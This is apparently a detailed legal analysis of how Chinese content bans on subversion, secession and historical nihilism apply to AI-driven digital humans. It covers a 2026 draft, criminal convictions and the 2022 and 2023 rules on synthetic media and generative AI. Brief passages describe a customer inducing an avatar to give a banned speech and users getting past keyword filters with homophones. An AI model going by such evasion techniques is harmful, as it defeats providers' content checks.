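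Biometric Update wrongly equates digital humans with chatbots, and it uses "state sovereignty" where the Chinese almost certainly means state power. But a journalist is unlikely to have invented the phrase about the socialist system, which usually appears alongside subversion in Chinese law.

The table compares the political items. "Not reported" means that none of these accounts mentions the item, though the full text of the draft may contain it.

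| Item | 2000 Measures, Art. 15 | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 12 (now 13) | 2020 provisions, Art. 6 | July 2026 revision, Art. 24 | The draft, Art. 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution's basic principles | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| State security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State honour and interests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| State secrets | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
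| Subversion of state power | "Subvert" | "Incite" | "Subvert" | "Incite" | "Incite" |
| Overthrow of the socialist system | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting the country | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unity of the state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorism and extremism | No separate item | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethnic hatred | "Incite" | "Advocate" | "Incite" | "Advocate" | Not reported |
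| Ethnic solidarity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Religious policy and cults | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, expanded | Not reported |
| Illegal gatherings and marches | No separate item | No | No | Yes | Not reported |
| Heroes, martyrs and official history | No | No | Heroes and martyrs | Heroes, martyrs, soldiers and veterans | "Historical nihilism" |
| Core socialist values | No | No | No | No | Yes |

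The draft's political wording follows the Cybersecurity Law rather than the Measures. The two texts differ on subversion, the socialist system, secession and terrorism, and the draft uses the law's version of all four. Nobody reports that the draft mentions the constitution's principles, state secrets or religious policy, which are in the Measures but not in the law's list. This is weaker evidence that the draft follows the law, because journalists may have left these items out to shorten the list.

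The drafters may not have copied the wording directly from the Cybersecurity Law. The same formula appears in the Criminal Law and in the human-like AI rules, whose wording Xinhua published, and the drafters could have taken it from any recent CAC text. But the CAC has clearly changed the wording it uses. Its provisions of December 2019 used the wording of 2000, but by 2026 it was using the Cybersecurity Law's wording in the digital human draft, the human-like AI rules and the revision of the Measures themselves.

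Outside politics, the draft looks more like the old list. Digital Policy Alert and Biometric Update both give the order as obscenity, pornography, gambling and violence. The Measures of 2000 and the provisions of 2020 use the same order, whereas the Cybersecurity Law's list does not mention gambling. The draft therefore seems to combine the newer wording for political items with the older wording for vices.

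Two of the draft's bans appear in none of the four general lists. The first is on content that breaches core socialist values. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the state promotes these values, and Article 23 of the July revision encourages people to publish content that upholds them, but neither text's content list bans content that breaches them. The second is on historical nihilism. It goes further than the protection of heroes and martyrs because a person can dispute the official account of an event without insulting anyone who died in it.

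### What a second ban adds

For most of the political items, repeating the ban does not change what anyone may say. The sentence about Xinjiang, for example, was already illegal for every speaker before the CAC wrote the draft. Mondaq reads the draft's repeated ban on false advertising as a signal that regulators will treat virtual humans like any other advertiser. The political items can be read the same way, which would leave an operator little room to argue that nobody "said" the words because the speaker was an animation.

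The older bans also give the draft legal authority. Under China's Legislation Law, a departmental rule may not add to people's obligations without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. The CAC can cite the Cybersecurity Law for the items on subversion, secession and the unity of the state. It has a weaker legal basis for the items on historical nihilism and core socialist values, at least where the content does not also insult a martyr or break some other law. An operator punished under one of those two items alone could argue that the CAC had exceeded its powers, although few Chinese companies would want to bring that case.

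These additions would also apply only to digital humans, because the catch-all in the Measures covers bans from laws and administrative regulations, and the draft would be neither. If a virtual teacher said that the land reform of the early 1950s did more harm than good, an inspector could call this historical nihilism under the draft. If a blogger typed the same opinion, the inspector would have to find another item that applied, such as the constitution's basic principles or the honour of the state. Officials may well find one, so the practical difference could be small.

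The general lists still ban items that don't appear in any reports on the draft, including state secrets, ethnic hatred and cults. A brand that checked its scripts only against Article 11 could therefore miss some of what the law forbids.

Repeating the ban in the draft also ties it to duties that deal with the avatar itself. Under the general rules, providers delete posts and restrict or close accounts, while Ma explains that the draft would require a provider that found a serious risk to suspend or end the service and deregister the digital human. If the clothing brand's avatar called for secession on Douyin, the platform could close the brand's account under existing law. The draft would also make the company that rents out the avatar withdraw it, so that the brand could not bring it back on another platform.

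The second ban would not add a second fine, because China's Administrative Penalty Law forbids the authorities to fine the same person twice for the same act. Where several rules provide for a fine, the highest one applies. The draft's ordinary fines stop at 100,000 yuan, while fines for network operators under the Cybersecurity Law can go far higher. The draft's fine would therefore seldom apply to a large platform that let the broadcast run.

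## What subversion, secession and national security mean in Chinese law

The draft uses the terms subversion, secession and national security without defining them. An inspector deciding whether something an avatar said broke Article 11 would have to take their meaning from older laws, mainly the Criminal Law, whose political phrases the content rules repeat. Chinese courts have applied that law to published words, so the inspector could consult verdicts as well as statutes.

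### Inciting secession and inciting subversion

Secession (Article 103) and subversion (Article 105) are both in the Criminal Law's chapter on crimes of endangering national security, which replaced a chapter on "counter-revolution" in 1997. Each article punishes people who organise, plot or carry out the act, and has a separate paragraph for people who only incite others to it. The sentences below come from the official translation, China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020).

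| Conduct | Secession (Art. 103) | Subversion (Art. 105) |
|---|---|---|
| Organising, plotting or carrying out: ringleaders and grave cases | 10 years to life; death in extreme cases | 10 years to life |
| The same: active participants | 3 to 10 years | 3 to 10 years |
| The same: other participants | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years |
| Inciting others: ordinary cases | Up to 5 years | Up to 5 years |
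| Inciting others: ringleaders and grave cases | 5 years or more | 5 years or more |

Apart from life sentences, a prison term for a single crime in China cannot normally exceed 15 years, so "5 years or more" means 5 to 15 years. In ordinary cases a court can impose a penalty lighter than prison, such as short-term custody or the loss of political rights. A court can also confiscate property, and must punish offenders more heavily if they colluded with people or organisations abroad.

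Articles 103 and 105 don't define splitting the country or subverting state power. Neither offence requires violence, so a wholly peaceful call can fall under either article. Armed rebellion is covered by a separate article. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone acted on the words. For inciting subversion, the prosecutor must also show that the offender acted "by spreading rumors, slandering, or any other means", but the last phrase removes most of that limit.

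Both offences require intent. Under Article 14 of the Criminal Law, people commit an intentional crime if they know their act will harm society and either want that result or let it happen. Carelessness is a crime only where a specific provision makes it one, and Articles 103 and 105 do not.

In the official translation of Article 103, "incite" applies to both splitting the country and undermining its unity. The clothing brand's avatar would therefore not commit this crime by including Taiwan in a list of countries, even if the list broke Article 11.

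The brand itself could not commit these crimes, because a Chinese company is criminally liable only for offences that the law expressly extends to organisations. Prosecutors would have to charge the people who planned, wrote or ran the broadcast.

### The definition of national security

"Endangering national security" is the title of a chapter in the Criminal Law, not a crime in itself. Courts can convict people only of the specific offences in the chapter, such as espionage or supplying state secrets to foreigners. The content rules ban endangering national security as a separate category, so the ban's scope depends on what "national security" means.

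Article 2 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), in DigiChina's English translation, defines national security as a situation in which the regime, sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, the people's welfare, economic and social development and "other major State interests" are free from danger and threats. The definition also includes the capacity to keep them that way. Article 3 makes political security the foundation of security work. Article 15 lists upholding the Party's leadership and punishing subversion and separatism among the state's security tasks. Article 23 adds culture, including core socialist values and resistance to "harmful culture".

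Article 2 defines national security as a condition of the country and does not list prohibited speech. An avatar that advised viewers to withdraw their savings from a struggling bank might count as a threat to economic development, even if the advice was sensible. The Ministry of State Security made a similar connection in December 2023, when it described gloomy talk about the Chinese economy as part of an attempt to contain the country.

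### The 2024 guidelines on Taiwan independence

Chinese authorities have explained secession in most detail in relation to Taiwan. On 21 June 2024 China's highest court, highest prosecutors' office and three ministries released guidelines on punishing "diehard" supporters of Taiwan independence, according to Xinhua's *China issues judicial guidelines on imposing criminal punishment* (2024). Officials went through the guidelines' 22 articles at a press conference, and CSIS, a Washington research institute, published the transcript in English as *Transcript of the Press Conference on the Opinions*.

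Ma Yan, a senior judge at the Supreme People's Court, listed four forms of secession:

- founding or directing an independence organisation, or drawing up its plans;
- trying to change Taiwan's legal status, for example by legislation or a referendum;
- trying to create an independent Taiwan internationally, for example by promoting its entry into bodies reserved for sovereign states;
- using an official position in education, culture, history or the news media to distort "the fact that Taiwan is a part of China", or to suppress supporters of unification.

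The last form can consist entirely of speech, yet it falls under the more serious offence of secession. The only specific form of inciting secession in the guidelines is stubbornly promoting independence, or a programme or plan for it, with the aim of splitting Taiwan from China. Both lists also have a catch-all item.

News coverage has sometimes blurred the difference between secession and inciting secession. The German broadcaster DW wrote that courts could now impose life imprisonment or death for "conducting or inciting secession". For incitement, Article 113 of the Criminal Law rules out the death penalty and Article 103 does not provide for life imprisonment. Guidelines from courts and ministries cannot override the Criminal Law.

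If the clothing brand's avatar read out an independence party's programme every week, the broadcast would come close to the listed form of incitement, though a prosecutor would still have to prove the aim. A careless shipping list would fall far short of it. The guidelines do not cover Xinjiang or Tibet, so a court would have less guidance on an avatar that called for the independence of either.

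The guidelines also allow trials in the defendant's absence and restate the rules on time limits. Prosecutors have 15 years to bring a serious incitement case, counted from the day the conduct ends. If a court treated a video that was still online as continuing conduct, the 15 years would not start until someone took it down.

### The ethnic unity law of 2026

The National People's Congress adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on 12 March 2026. JURIST's *China passes 'ethnic unity' law critics say threatens minority rights* gives the vote as 2,756 to three, with three abstentions. The law took effect on 1 July. The "unity" in its title means ethnic solidarity (民族团结).

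Wei (2026), in *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, sets out the final text of Article 31, on online content, beside two earlier drafts. The final text bars organisations and individuals from making and spreading text, pictures, audio or video containing ethnic hatred, ethnic discrimination or other content that undermines ethnic unity and progress. A network operator that finds such content among its users' posts must immediately stop transmitting it, remove it, prevent it from spreading, keep records and report to the authorities. The September 2025 draft required only unspecified "handling measures", records and a report.

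Since July, an avatar that incited hatred of Uyghurs would break a national law, whether or not Article 11 of the draft protects ethnic solidarity. The law would not cover insults to people from Henan, because they are a regional group rather than an ethnic one.

The law does not define "undermining ethnic unity and progress", the phrase that most of its liability provisions depend on. Article 58 leaves penalties, from police punishments to criminal prosecution, to other laws. Article 62 does the same for organising or inciting "ethnic separatist" activities that amount to crimes, so it creates no new criminal penalty. Article 63 extends liability to organisations and individuals outside China.

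Xinhua's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026) describes the law's purpose as strengthening cohesion and common prosperity among all 56 ethnic groups. Critics expect the law to widen what counts as separatism. Reuters' *China passes new ethnic minority law, prioritises use of Mandarin* (2026) reports their fear that anyone who challenges "unity" could be punished as a separatist. Dang (2026), in *'Ethnic unity' law sparks fears of forced integration*, describes a similar concern about demands for cultural autonomy.

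Zhang defends the law in *How to perceive the Ethnic Unity and Progress Promotion Law of China?*, writing that it uses "firm and explicit language" to set clear rules. The law is fairly clear about what operators must do after they find banned content, but less clear about what content is banned. For example, Article 15 makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching. If an avatar urged Mongolian parents to demand lessons in Mongolian, an official could decide that it had undermined ethnic unity, even though it expressed no hatred of anyone.

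### Three convictions for published words

#### Liu Xiaobo

Liu Xiaobo, a writer and critic of one-party rule, published six essays on overseas Chinese-language websites between October 2005 and August 2007. In 2008 he helped draft Charter 08, a petition for constitutional democracy. On 25 December 2009 a Beijing court convicted him of inciting subversion and sentenced him to 11 years in prison and two years' loss of political rights.

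The court classed some of his words as slander and others as incitement, according to the translation in Human Rights in China's *Beijing Municipal No. 1 Intermediate People's Court -- Criminal Verdict* (2010). The slander included a statement that generations of Communist dictators had cared most about their own power and "least about human life". The incitement included the phrase "changing the regime by changing society" and the Charter's proposal to end one party's monopoly on power. None of the quoted passages calls for violence.

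Most of the evidence was about who had written and distributed the texts. Police searched Liu's home and examined three computers. They also counted 57 page views for one essay, 748 for the most popular essay, and 5,154 for copies of Charter 08 within days of its release. None of the 19 numbered items dealt with whether Liu's statements were false or whether any reader had tried to overthrow the government.

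Liu argued that he had only exercised his constitutional right to free speech. In their defence statement, published by Human Rights in China, his lawyers accepted the basic facts but argued that the charge "cannot be established". But the court found that he had intended to overthrow state power and the socialist system. It stressed his use of the internet, according to *Beijing Court Sentences Liu Xiaobo to 11 Years* from the CECC, a US congressional commission on China. A higher court rejected his appeal in February 2010.

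#### Ilham Tohti

Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist, taught at a university in Beijing and ran Uighur Online, a website about relations between Uyghurs and Han Chinese. In September 2014 a court in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, sentenced him to life imprisonment and confiscated his property. Prosecutors relied on his lectures, articles, interviews and website. They also accused him of leading a separatist group that included several of his students.

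Prosecutors charged Ilham with secession itself, under the first paragraph of Article 103, rather than incitement. They treated running the website and recruiting students to work on it as organised activity, which made a life sentence possible. Ilham denied supporting independence, and had publicly argued that China should properly carry out its own law on regional autonomy.

#### Li Yanhe

Li Yanhe, who was born in mainland China, was editor-in-chief of Gusa Publishing in Taiwan. Chinese authorities detained him in 2023 while he was visiting Shanghai. According to Human Rights in China's *Taiwanese Publisher Sentenced for "Secession" in Mainland China*, his company was known for books on Chinese history, including sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre.

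A Shanghai court convicted Li Yanhe of inciting secession on 17 February 2025. It sentenced him to three years in prison, one year's loss of political rights and a financial penalty of 50,000 yuan, according to Global Times' *Shanghai court sentences Li Yanhe to three years in prison*. Officials said he had pleaded guilty and not appealed. They described the sentencing as public, but Taiwan's authorities complained of a secret trial, according to Reuters' *Taiwan-based publisher convicted in China on secession charge* (2025).

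*Taiwan-based publisher sentenced to three years for inciting secession* (Li, 2025) reported that the Taiwan Affairs Office's spokesman, Chen Binhua, called the proceedings "open and fair". But he was reluctant to discuss the details of the case, and the official statements in these reports do not identify a book or a sentence that incited secession. China's highest judicial authority confirmed the three-year term in March 2026, according to ChinaAid's *Chinese Court Sentences Taiwanese Publisher Fu Cha to Three Years in Prison* (2026).

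### Whether a speaker can know the line

International human rights law allows states to restrict speech to protect national security. But in its 2011 comment on freedom of expression, the UN Human Rights Committee said such laws must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct. China has signed the treaty that the committee oversees but has not ratified it.

UN human rights experts have repeatedly complained to China about how it uses Articles 103 and 105, according to *UN Experts on China's Abuse of National Security* (2022) by ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva. Other critics object to how the rules are worded. *The Metastasis of "National Security" in China*, a post on the legal blog I-CONnect, calls the National Security Law's definition of national security "sweeping". *New guidelines intensify attack on freedom of expression in Taiwan*, by the free-expression group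 ARTICLE 19, says the 2024 guidelines punish "vaguely defined" support for independence.

Chinese officials reject this. In 2015 Zheng Shuna, a senior official of the national legislature, called the definition of national security interests "very clear-cut" and no broader than other countries', according to C3S, an Indian research centre on China. When a Hong Kong reporter asked in 2024 whether the Taiwan guidelines would affect free speech, Chen said every country punishes separatists and the guidelines concern only a very small number of people.

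The criminal law scholar Gao Mingxuan gave a fuller answer after Liu won the Nobel Peace Prize, in Xinhua's *So-Called "Punishment Because of Speech" Is a Misreading of the Judgment* (2010). He said inciting subversion is a crime only if the person uses rumour, slander or other means and the act seriously threatens society. Gao thought Liu's acts posed such a threat because of the reach of his essays, the collection of signatures, foreign use of Liu's words against China, and his earlier punishments.

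Gao also listed foreign laws against sedition, hate speech and Holocaust denial, which show that democracies punish some speech that doesn't call for violence. The list is less helpful on subversion, because the US statute he cited concerns overthrowing the government by force, violence or assassination. He concluded that Liu's conviction would also satisfy the American "clear and present danger" test, which the US Supreme Court had replaced with a stricter one in 1969. The newer test protects political advocacy unless the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

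The vagueness objection is weakest in Liu's case. He had already been punished for political activity, and any Chinese writer who called for an end to one-party rule in 2008 would have known it was dangerous. Even so, he could not have known from the wording of Article 105 whether he would go to prison. More than 10,000 people eventually signed Charter 08, and the authorities prosecuted very few of them. Gao's own account attributes part of the difference in treatment to Liu's past and to what foreigners did with his words, neither of which a reader could find in the text of an essay.

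Ilham's conviction is harder to reconcile with a clear rule. He asked the government to apply an existing Chinese law, and someone could read Article 103 carefully without learning that such a request might contribute to a life sentence. The government says he led a separatist group, but much of the evidence for the group was the website and the students' work on it.

The public cannot test either side's argument in Li's case because the authorities have not explained which words were criminal. The 2024 guidelines appeared more than a year after his detention, so they could not have warned him. They help other speakers to some extent, because they name typical acts and require an aim. But Chen's assurance that they affect few people is about how often officials will use them, so speakers still have to guess what the catch-all items cover.

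### The crime and the content ban

A criminal conviction requires a court and proof of intent. To enforce the content ban, a regulator or platform only has to decide that a broadcast falls into a forbidden category. It may not know who wrote the content or why, and a platform often has to decide during the broadcast.

The ban therefore covers more speech than the crime does. Gao accepts that some inciting speech is not serious enough to prosecute, but the content rules have no such threshold, so the same speech is still illegal content. Moderators also have little reason to leave up a doubtful sentence, because the platform risks punishment for keeping it but seldom for removing it.

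Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a company that proves it was not at fault escapes punishment unless another law or State Council regulation provides otherwise. In a criminal trial, by contrast, the prosecutor has to prove intent.

### Intent when a model composed the words

Gao wrote that Liu's purpose was apparent from the literal meaning of his words. Inferring intent this way assumes that the defendant chose the words. If the brand's staff wrote a script calling for Xinjiang's independence, a court could reason about them as it did about Liu, even though an avatar read the script aloud. The same is true of a performer who speaks through a digital figure.

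If a customer gets the avatar to give a separatist speech and posts the clip, the customer has requested and spread the speech but hasn't written it. The customer's instructions would therefore be better evidence of intent than the speech itself. They might show that the customer wanted to recruit separatists, or only to embarrass the brand.

Intent is difficult to prove when nobody asked for the speech. For example, a viewer might ask the avatar about cotton, and the model might answer with a call for Xinjiang to secede. The answer may read exactly like incitement, but it is not evidence that any person wanted secession. A prosecutor would have to look for that evidence in, for instance, the provider's instructions to the model, its choice of training material, or its response to earlier complaints.

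The provider's managers might know that the avatar has made such speeches before and leave it running because it sells coats. Under Article 14 of the Criminal Law, letting a known harm happen can count as intent. But the court in Liu's case found an intention to overthrow the state, and the Taiwan guidelines require an aim of splitting Taiwan from China. If incitement always requires such an aim, the managers' indifference would not be enough. No Chinese court appears to have decided whether it does when a model composed the words.

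The size of an avatar's audience would be much easier to prove than intent. The police in Liu's case counted a few hundred hits for most of his essays, while an avatar such as Fang Taozi can have hundreds of thousands of followers. If a court measured the threat to society partly by audience size, as Gao did, a popular avatar could meet that requirement with one broadcast.

Prosecutors could also use Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law, which doesn't require a political aim. It punishes network service providers that neglect their legal duties to manage information security and refuse to correct this after an official order, if serious consequences follow, such as illegal content spreading widely. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and companies can be convicted too. A provider that ignored an order to fix its avatar would be much easier to convict of this offence than of inciting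 secession.

The Ministry of Public Security's draft law on preventing cybercrime, released in January 2026, would add duties that apply before any such order. It would forbid people to supply computing power, hosting or similar help to someone they know to be breaking the law online. Providers of AI services would also have to detect and block users' illegal activity, keep records and report it to the police, and a provider could break these duties without knowing what its avatar had said. Fines would run up to 5 million yuan in serious cases.

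## The deep synthesis rules of 2022: the ban reaches synthetic faces and voices

The Criminal Law and the general content lists apply to a statement regardless of how the face or voice delivering it was made. The CAC first issued a separate rule for generated faces and voices in 2022. It released its deep synthesis provisions for comment on 28 January, issued the final text with two ministries on 25 November and posted it online on 11 December. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023).

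Earlier rules had dealt with the technology in passing. *虚拟数字人系列之六*, a law firm's guide to digital humans (Duan 段, Xu 徐 and Wang 王, 2022), cites 2019 provisions on online audio and video and 2021 measures on livestream selling, which already required security assessments for virtual figures. In its explanatory note, reproduced in Chinese in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), the CAC said it was going further because people were using deep synthesis to spread illegal information, defame others and impersonate them for fraud. It thought this could even endanger national security.

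### Which digital humans the rules cover

Article 23 of the final text defines deep synthesis technology as the use of deep learning, virtual reality or other "generative and synthetic algorithms" (生成合成类算法) to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Its examples include text-to-speech, face generation, face replacement, and the manipulation of a person's expression or posture. Unlike the January draft, the final text also mentions tools that generate or edit "digital characters" (数字人物).

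A typical avatar uses several of these technologies, but using any one of them is enough for the rules to apply. They apply even if the clothing brand's staff write every word of a sales pitch and the avatar only reads it in a synthetic voice.

Figures driven by performers are harder to classify. Duan, Xu and Wang, writing about the January draft, treated the movements of such a figure as posture manipulation, which would bring most virtual idols under the rules. But an artist may model a character by hand, and a performer may move it with a motion-capture suit and speak in her own voice while ordinary graphics software draws it. In that case the software transfers her movements to the model and arguably generates nothing. Some streamers' software uses a neural network to read expressions from a webcam, but that network analyses a face rather than generating one.

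An official could reply that the definition also mentions virtual reality and "digital simulation", which are broad enough to include the character. The text supports either reading. But if the performer changed her voice with AI, the voice alone would bring the broadcast under the rules.

### Article 6 and the borrowed ban

Article 6 forbids any organisation or individual to use deep synthesis services to make, copy, publish or spread information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. This covers the political content banned by the lists in the Cybersecurity Law and the Internet Information Services Measures, although Article 6 does not itself use the words "subversion" or "secession".

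Because Article 6 borrows its ban from other laws, it can also cover new content without the CAC amending it. When the ethnic unity law took effect in July 2026, its ban on content that undermines ethnic unity began to apply through Article 6 too. Bans that exist only in departmental rules do not apply through Article 6.

Article 6 also forbids activities that endanger national security and interests, harm the national image, damage the public interest or disturb economic and social order. The term "national image" (国家形象) is unusual because the Cybersecurity Law's list includes the state's honour and interests but not its image. An official might apply this ban to a generated video of a Chinese diplomat drunk at a summit.

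It is unclear whether harm to the national image is enough by itself. AGORA's English translation of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) lists these activities as examples of what laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. On that reading, the official would need another legal ban that covered the video, such as the one protecting the state's honour. This seems the better reading because the Chinese sentence has the same structure, but a provider would take a risk by relying on it.

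The political wording changed considerably between January and November 2022:

| Subject | January draft, Art. 6 | Final text, Art. 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting subversion | Named | Covered only by reference to other law |
| Secession and national unity | Not named | Not named |
| Social stability | Named | Not named, but "economic and social order" is |
| National interests and image | Not named | Named |
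| False content | All "false information" | "Fake news information" |
| Where other bans come from | "Laws and regulations" | "Laws and administrative regulations" |

Subversive speech stayed illegal under the older laws, and a short list that included subversion but not secession could have confused readers. The change in the last row narrows the ban a little, because "laws and regulations" (法律法规) can include regulations that provincial legislatures pass, while "administrative regulations" come only from the State Council.

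The narrower wording on false content matters more to people who make avatars, because a ban on all false information, taken literally, would have covered fictional dramas.

### News from approved sources

The second paragraph of Article 6, which has no counterpart in the January draft, bars providers and users from using deep synthesis to make or spread fake news. Anyone who republishes news made with deep synthesis must take it from an outlet that the authorities have approved as a source for online news. The CAC's October 2021 list had 1,358 such outlets and no longer included Caixin, a financial magazine known for its investigations.

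The brand could therefore repost a bulletin by the virtual newsreader of Xinhua, the state news agency, but not an independent blogger's bulletin made with the same software, even an accurate one, because the status of the outlet matters as well as the truth of the report.

"News" has a broad meaning here. The CAC's 2017 rules on online news services define it as reports and commentary on politics, the economy, military affairs, diplomacy and other public matters, and on emergencies. An avatar selling coats that complained about a late flood warning would be commenting on an emergency. The complaint could fall under the fake news ban if it was false. Even if it was true, a brand that regularly offered such commentary would need a news licence.

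Article 12 of the CAC's July 2026 revision of the Internet Information Services Measures would add a requirement that people who work in online news hold a qualification and undergo training and assessment. A computer-driven presenter cannot hold a qualification, so the requirement would presumably apply to the editors who prepare its bulletins. A performer who reads the news through a digital figure might also need to qualify.

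### How providers must enforce the ban

The provider, which in the running example is the company that rents out the avatar, does most of the practical work. It must verify the brand's identity before the brand can publish anything. It can identify a company by its official registration code, and an individual by a mobile number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service. If someone later uses the avatar to call for secession, the police can ask the provider who it was.

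Article 10 requires the provider to review both what users enter and what the system produces, by technical means or by hand. If the brand types "Xinjiang should be its own country" into the script box, an input check could stop the sentence before the avatar speaks. An output check is necessary when the script is harmless but the model adds prohibited content. With a live performer, the input is speech, so the provider has to review it almost as fast as viewers hear it.

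The provider must also build a database of features (特征库) for recognising illegal and undesirable content, with rules for what goes into it. The text does not define a "feature", which could be a banned phrase, the digital fingerprint of a known image or a pattern that a classifier has learned. Such a database is best at catching previously seen material. Chinese internet users have long evaded keyword filters with puns and homophones, and a synthetic voice can read a homophone aloud so that it sounds exactly like the banned word.

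A provider that finds illegal or undesirable content must deal with it, keep records and report promptly to the authorities. Deleting the brand's separatist script without reporting it would therefore break the final rules. The corresponding article of the January draft, in DigiChina's translation, did not include the duty to report. The provider must also act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. For false information, Article 11 also requires the provider to refute the rumour.

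Article 15 applies before anyone uses a tool to produce content. It requires providers and technical supporters to carry out a security assessment, or hire a professional body to do so, if they offer tools that generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information. The same duty covers tools that generate or edit "special objects" and scenes that may involve national security, the national image, national interests or the public interest. The rules do not explain what makes an object special, but a tool that placed an avatar among military vehicles would probably be covered.

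A service needs this assessment whether or not it has opinion or mobilisation capacity, so a small firm that sells synthetic voices for audiobooks needs one too. Services that do have that capacity must also file their algorithms and assess new products and functions before launching them.

### Enforcement since 2023

The best-known action against generated presenters began on 6 April 2023, about three months after the rules took effect, when the CAC made platforms look for accounts that posed as news organisations or presenters. By mid-May the platforms had closed more than 107,000 accounts and removed 835,000 items, according to *Social media accounts closed for fake news* (Cao, 2023). *China shuts 100,000 fake news social media accounts, ramps up content cleanup* (Orr and Baptista, 2023) describes many of the targets as imitations of state-controlled media.

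ForkLog's *China launches campaign to combat AI-generated fake news* reports that the CAC mentioned virtual AI hosts and fake studio scenes as part of the problem. An invented presenter at a convincing news desk could make a rumour look like an official broadcast.

The totals do not show how many of the accounts used AI. They could include accounts that only copied a broadcaster's logo, which the CAC could have closed under older rules on account names and online news. So the campaign shows that the CAC objected to synthetic newsreaders, but it is weak evidence of how often officials used the deep synthesis rules.

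In a smaller case with a clearer connection to the rules, police in Gansu province detained a man surnamed Hong in May 2023. He had used ChatGPT to write reports of a train crash that never happened. More than 20 accounts posted the story, which reported nine deaths and attracted over 15,000 clicks. The police referred to the deep synthesis rules but held Hong on suspicion of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", an offence in the Criminal Law.

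They had to find a charge in another law, because the deep synthesis rules create no offences or fines of their own. A user such as Hong breaks Article 6, but Article 22 leaves penalties to other laws, and its sentence on punishing breaches of the rules mentions only providers and technical supporters.

Both actions concerned fake news. Neither was a prosecution for secession or subversion delivered through a synthetic face.

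### The labelling rules of September 2025

The deep synthesis rules already required a conspicuous label where generated content might confuse the public, along with a technical mark that did not interfere with use. Separate measures, in force since 1 September 2025, explain how to label AI-generated content. Xie, Ren and Zhou describe an explicit label, which viewers can see or hear, and an implicit label in the file's metadata, which contains the provider's name or code and a number for the content.

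The metadata helps officials enforce the political bans. If someone reposts a clip of the brand's avatar calling for secession, an investigator can use the metadata to find the provider, then use the provider's identity records to find the brand. This doesn't work if a viewer films the screen with a phone, because the new file has none of the original metadata.

The 2026 draft builds on these measures, as Biometric Update notes, but its "digital human" label has a different purpose. A hand-modelled figure with a live performer may contain no AI-generated material to label, but the draft would still require the words "digital human" on screen.

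### What the 2026 draft adds

Most computer-driven avatars have therefore been under a political ban since January 2023. Under the 2022 rules, someone checking a script has to look up the prohibited subjects in other laws. Article 11 of the draft would list them, including subversion and secession. The draft would also add bans on historical nihilism and on content that breaches core socialist values.

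The draft's wider definition would settle that a motion-capture performer's digital figure is covered, whether or not an algorithm generated any of it. The drafters clearly had performers in mind, as Xie, Ren and Zhou point to a clause that protects the personal information of people who drive digital humans and their freedom to choose their work.

The largest change is for service users. Under the 2022 rules, the clothing brand has to identify itself, obey Article 6, leave the labels in place and get consent from anyone whose face or voice it edits. The draft would require it to monitor risks, keep records and manage the "direction" (导向) of its content, a term that in Chinese media policy includes political direction. Huang reads Article 15 as also requiring users to have suitable staff and technology for this, in proportion to the size of the business. Ma describes the staffing duty as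 applying to providers, a difference that matters to small businesses.

The deep synthesis rules would still be needed for synthetic speech without a visible figure. If someone cloned a famous actor's voice and used it in a podcast to call for Tibet's independence, those rules would apply but the draft would not, because no figure appears.

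## The generative AI rules of 2023: how a ban becomes a test

Digital humans often answer viewers' questions without a script. A language model composes the answer, a speech engine voices it and animation software moves the lips. A filter may catch a banned sentence before it is spoken, but Chinese regulators also want the model itself to be unlikely to produce one. This requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023.

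### Article 4 beside the draft

The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 2, they cover services that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, so they can apply to an avatar's voice and moving image as well as its words. They probably do not cover an avatar that uses no generative AI, such as a virtual shop assistant that picks from a set of recorded answers.

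Article 2 also gives priority to any separate state rules on news, publishing, film and the arts. Xie, Ren and Zhou summarise this as an exemption for those fields, but a virtual newsreader that runs on a language model would still have to follow the Measures on anything the news rules don't cover.

Article 4 binds users of generative AI services as well as providers. Its first item requires them to uphold core socialist values and prohibits them from generating several kinds of content, with the political offences listed first.

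| Subject | 2023 Interim Measures, Art. 4 | The draft, Art. 11, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Generating | Generating or spreading |
| Subversion and the socialist system | Inciting subversion or overthrow | The same |
| National security | "National security and interests" | National security |
| National image | Yes | Not reported |
| Secession and national unity | Yes | Yes |
| Social stability | Yes | Not reported |
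| Terrorism and extremism | Yes | Yes |
| Ethnic hatred and discrimination | Yes | Not reported |
| Core socialist values | A duty to uphold them | A ban on content that breaches them |
| Historical nihilism | No | Yes |

Both texts list the same core political offences. The Measures also list damage to the national image and to social stability, and the avatar's complaint about a late flood warning could fall under either of these more easily than under subversion or secession.

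The list in Article 4 ends by describing its items as content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. Read literally, it creates no new political offence and only gives examples of what was already illegal. The Measures also introduce the list with core socialist values as a principle and omit the separate ban reported in the draft.

### From withdrawal to testing

Before 2023, a company whose chatbot gave the wrong political answer could remove it. In the summer of 2017 Tencent took BabyQ, a chatbot made by the Beijing firm Turing Robot, off its messaging service QQ. When a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party", BabyQ had asked whether anything so corrupt and incompetent could last. It had also answered no when asked whether it loved the Party. A few days later journalists tried a version on the developer's website, and it suggested changing the subject.

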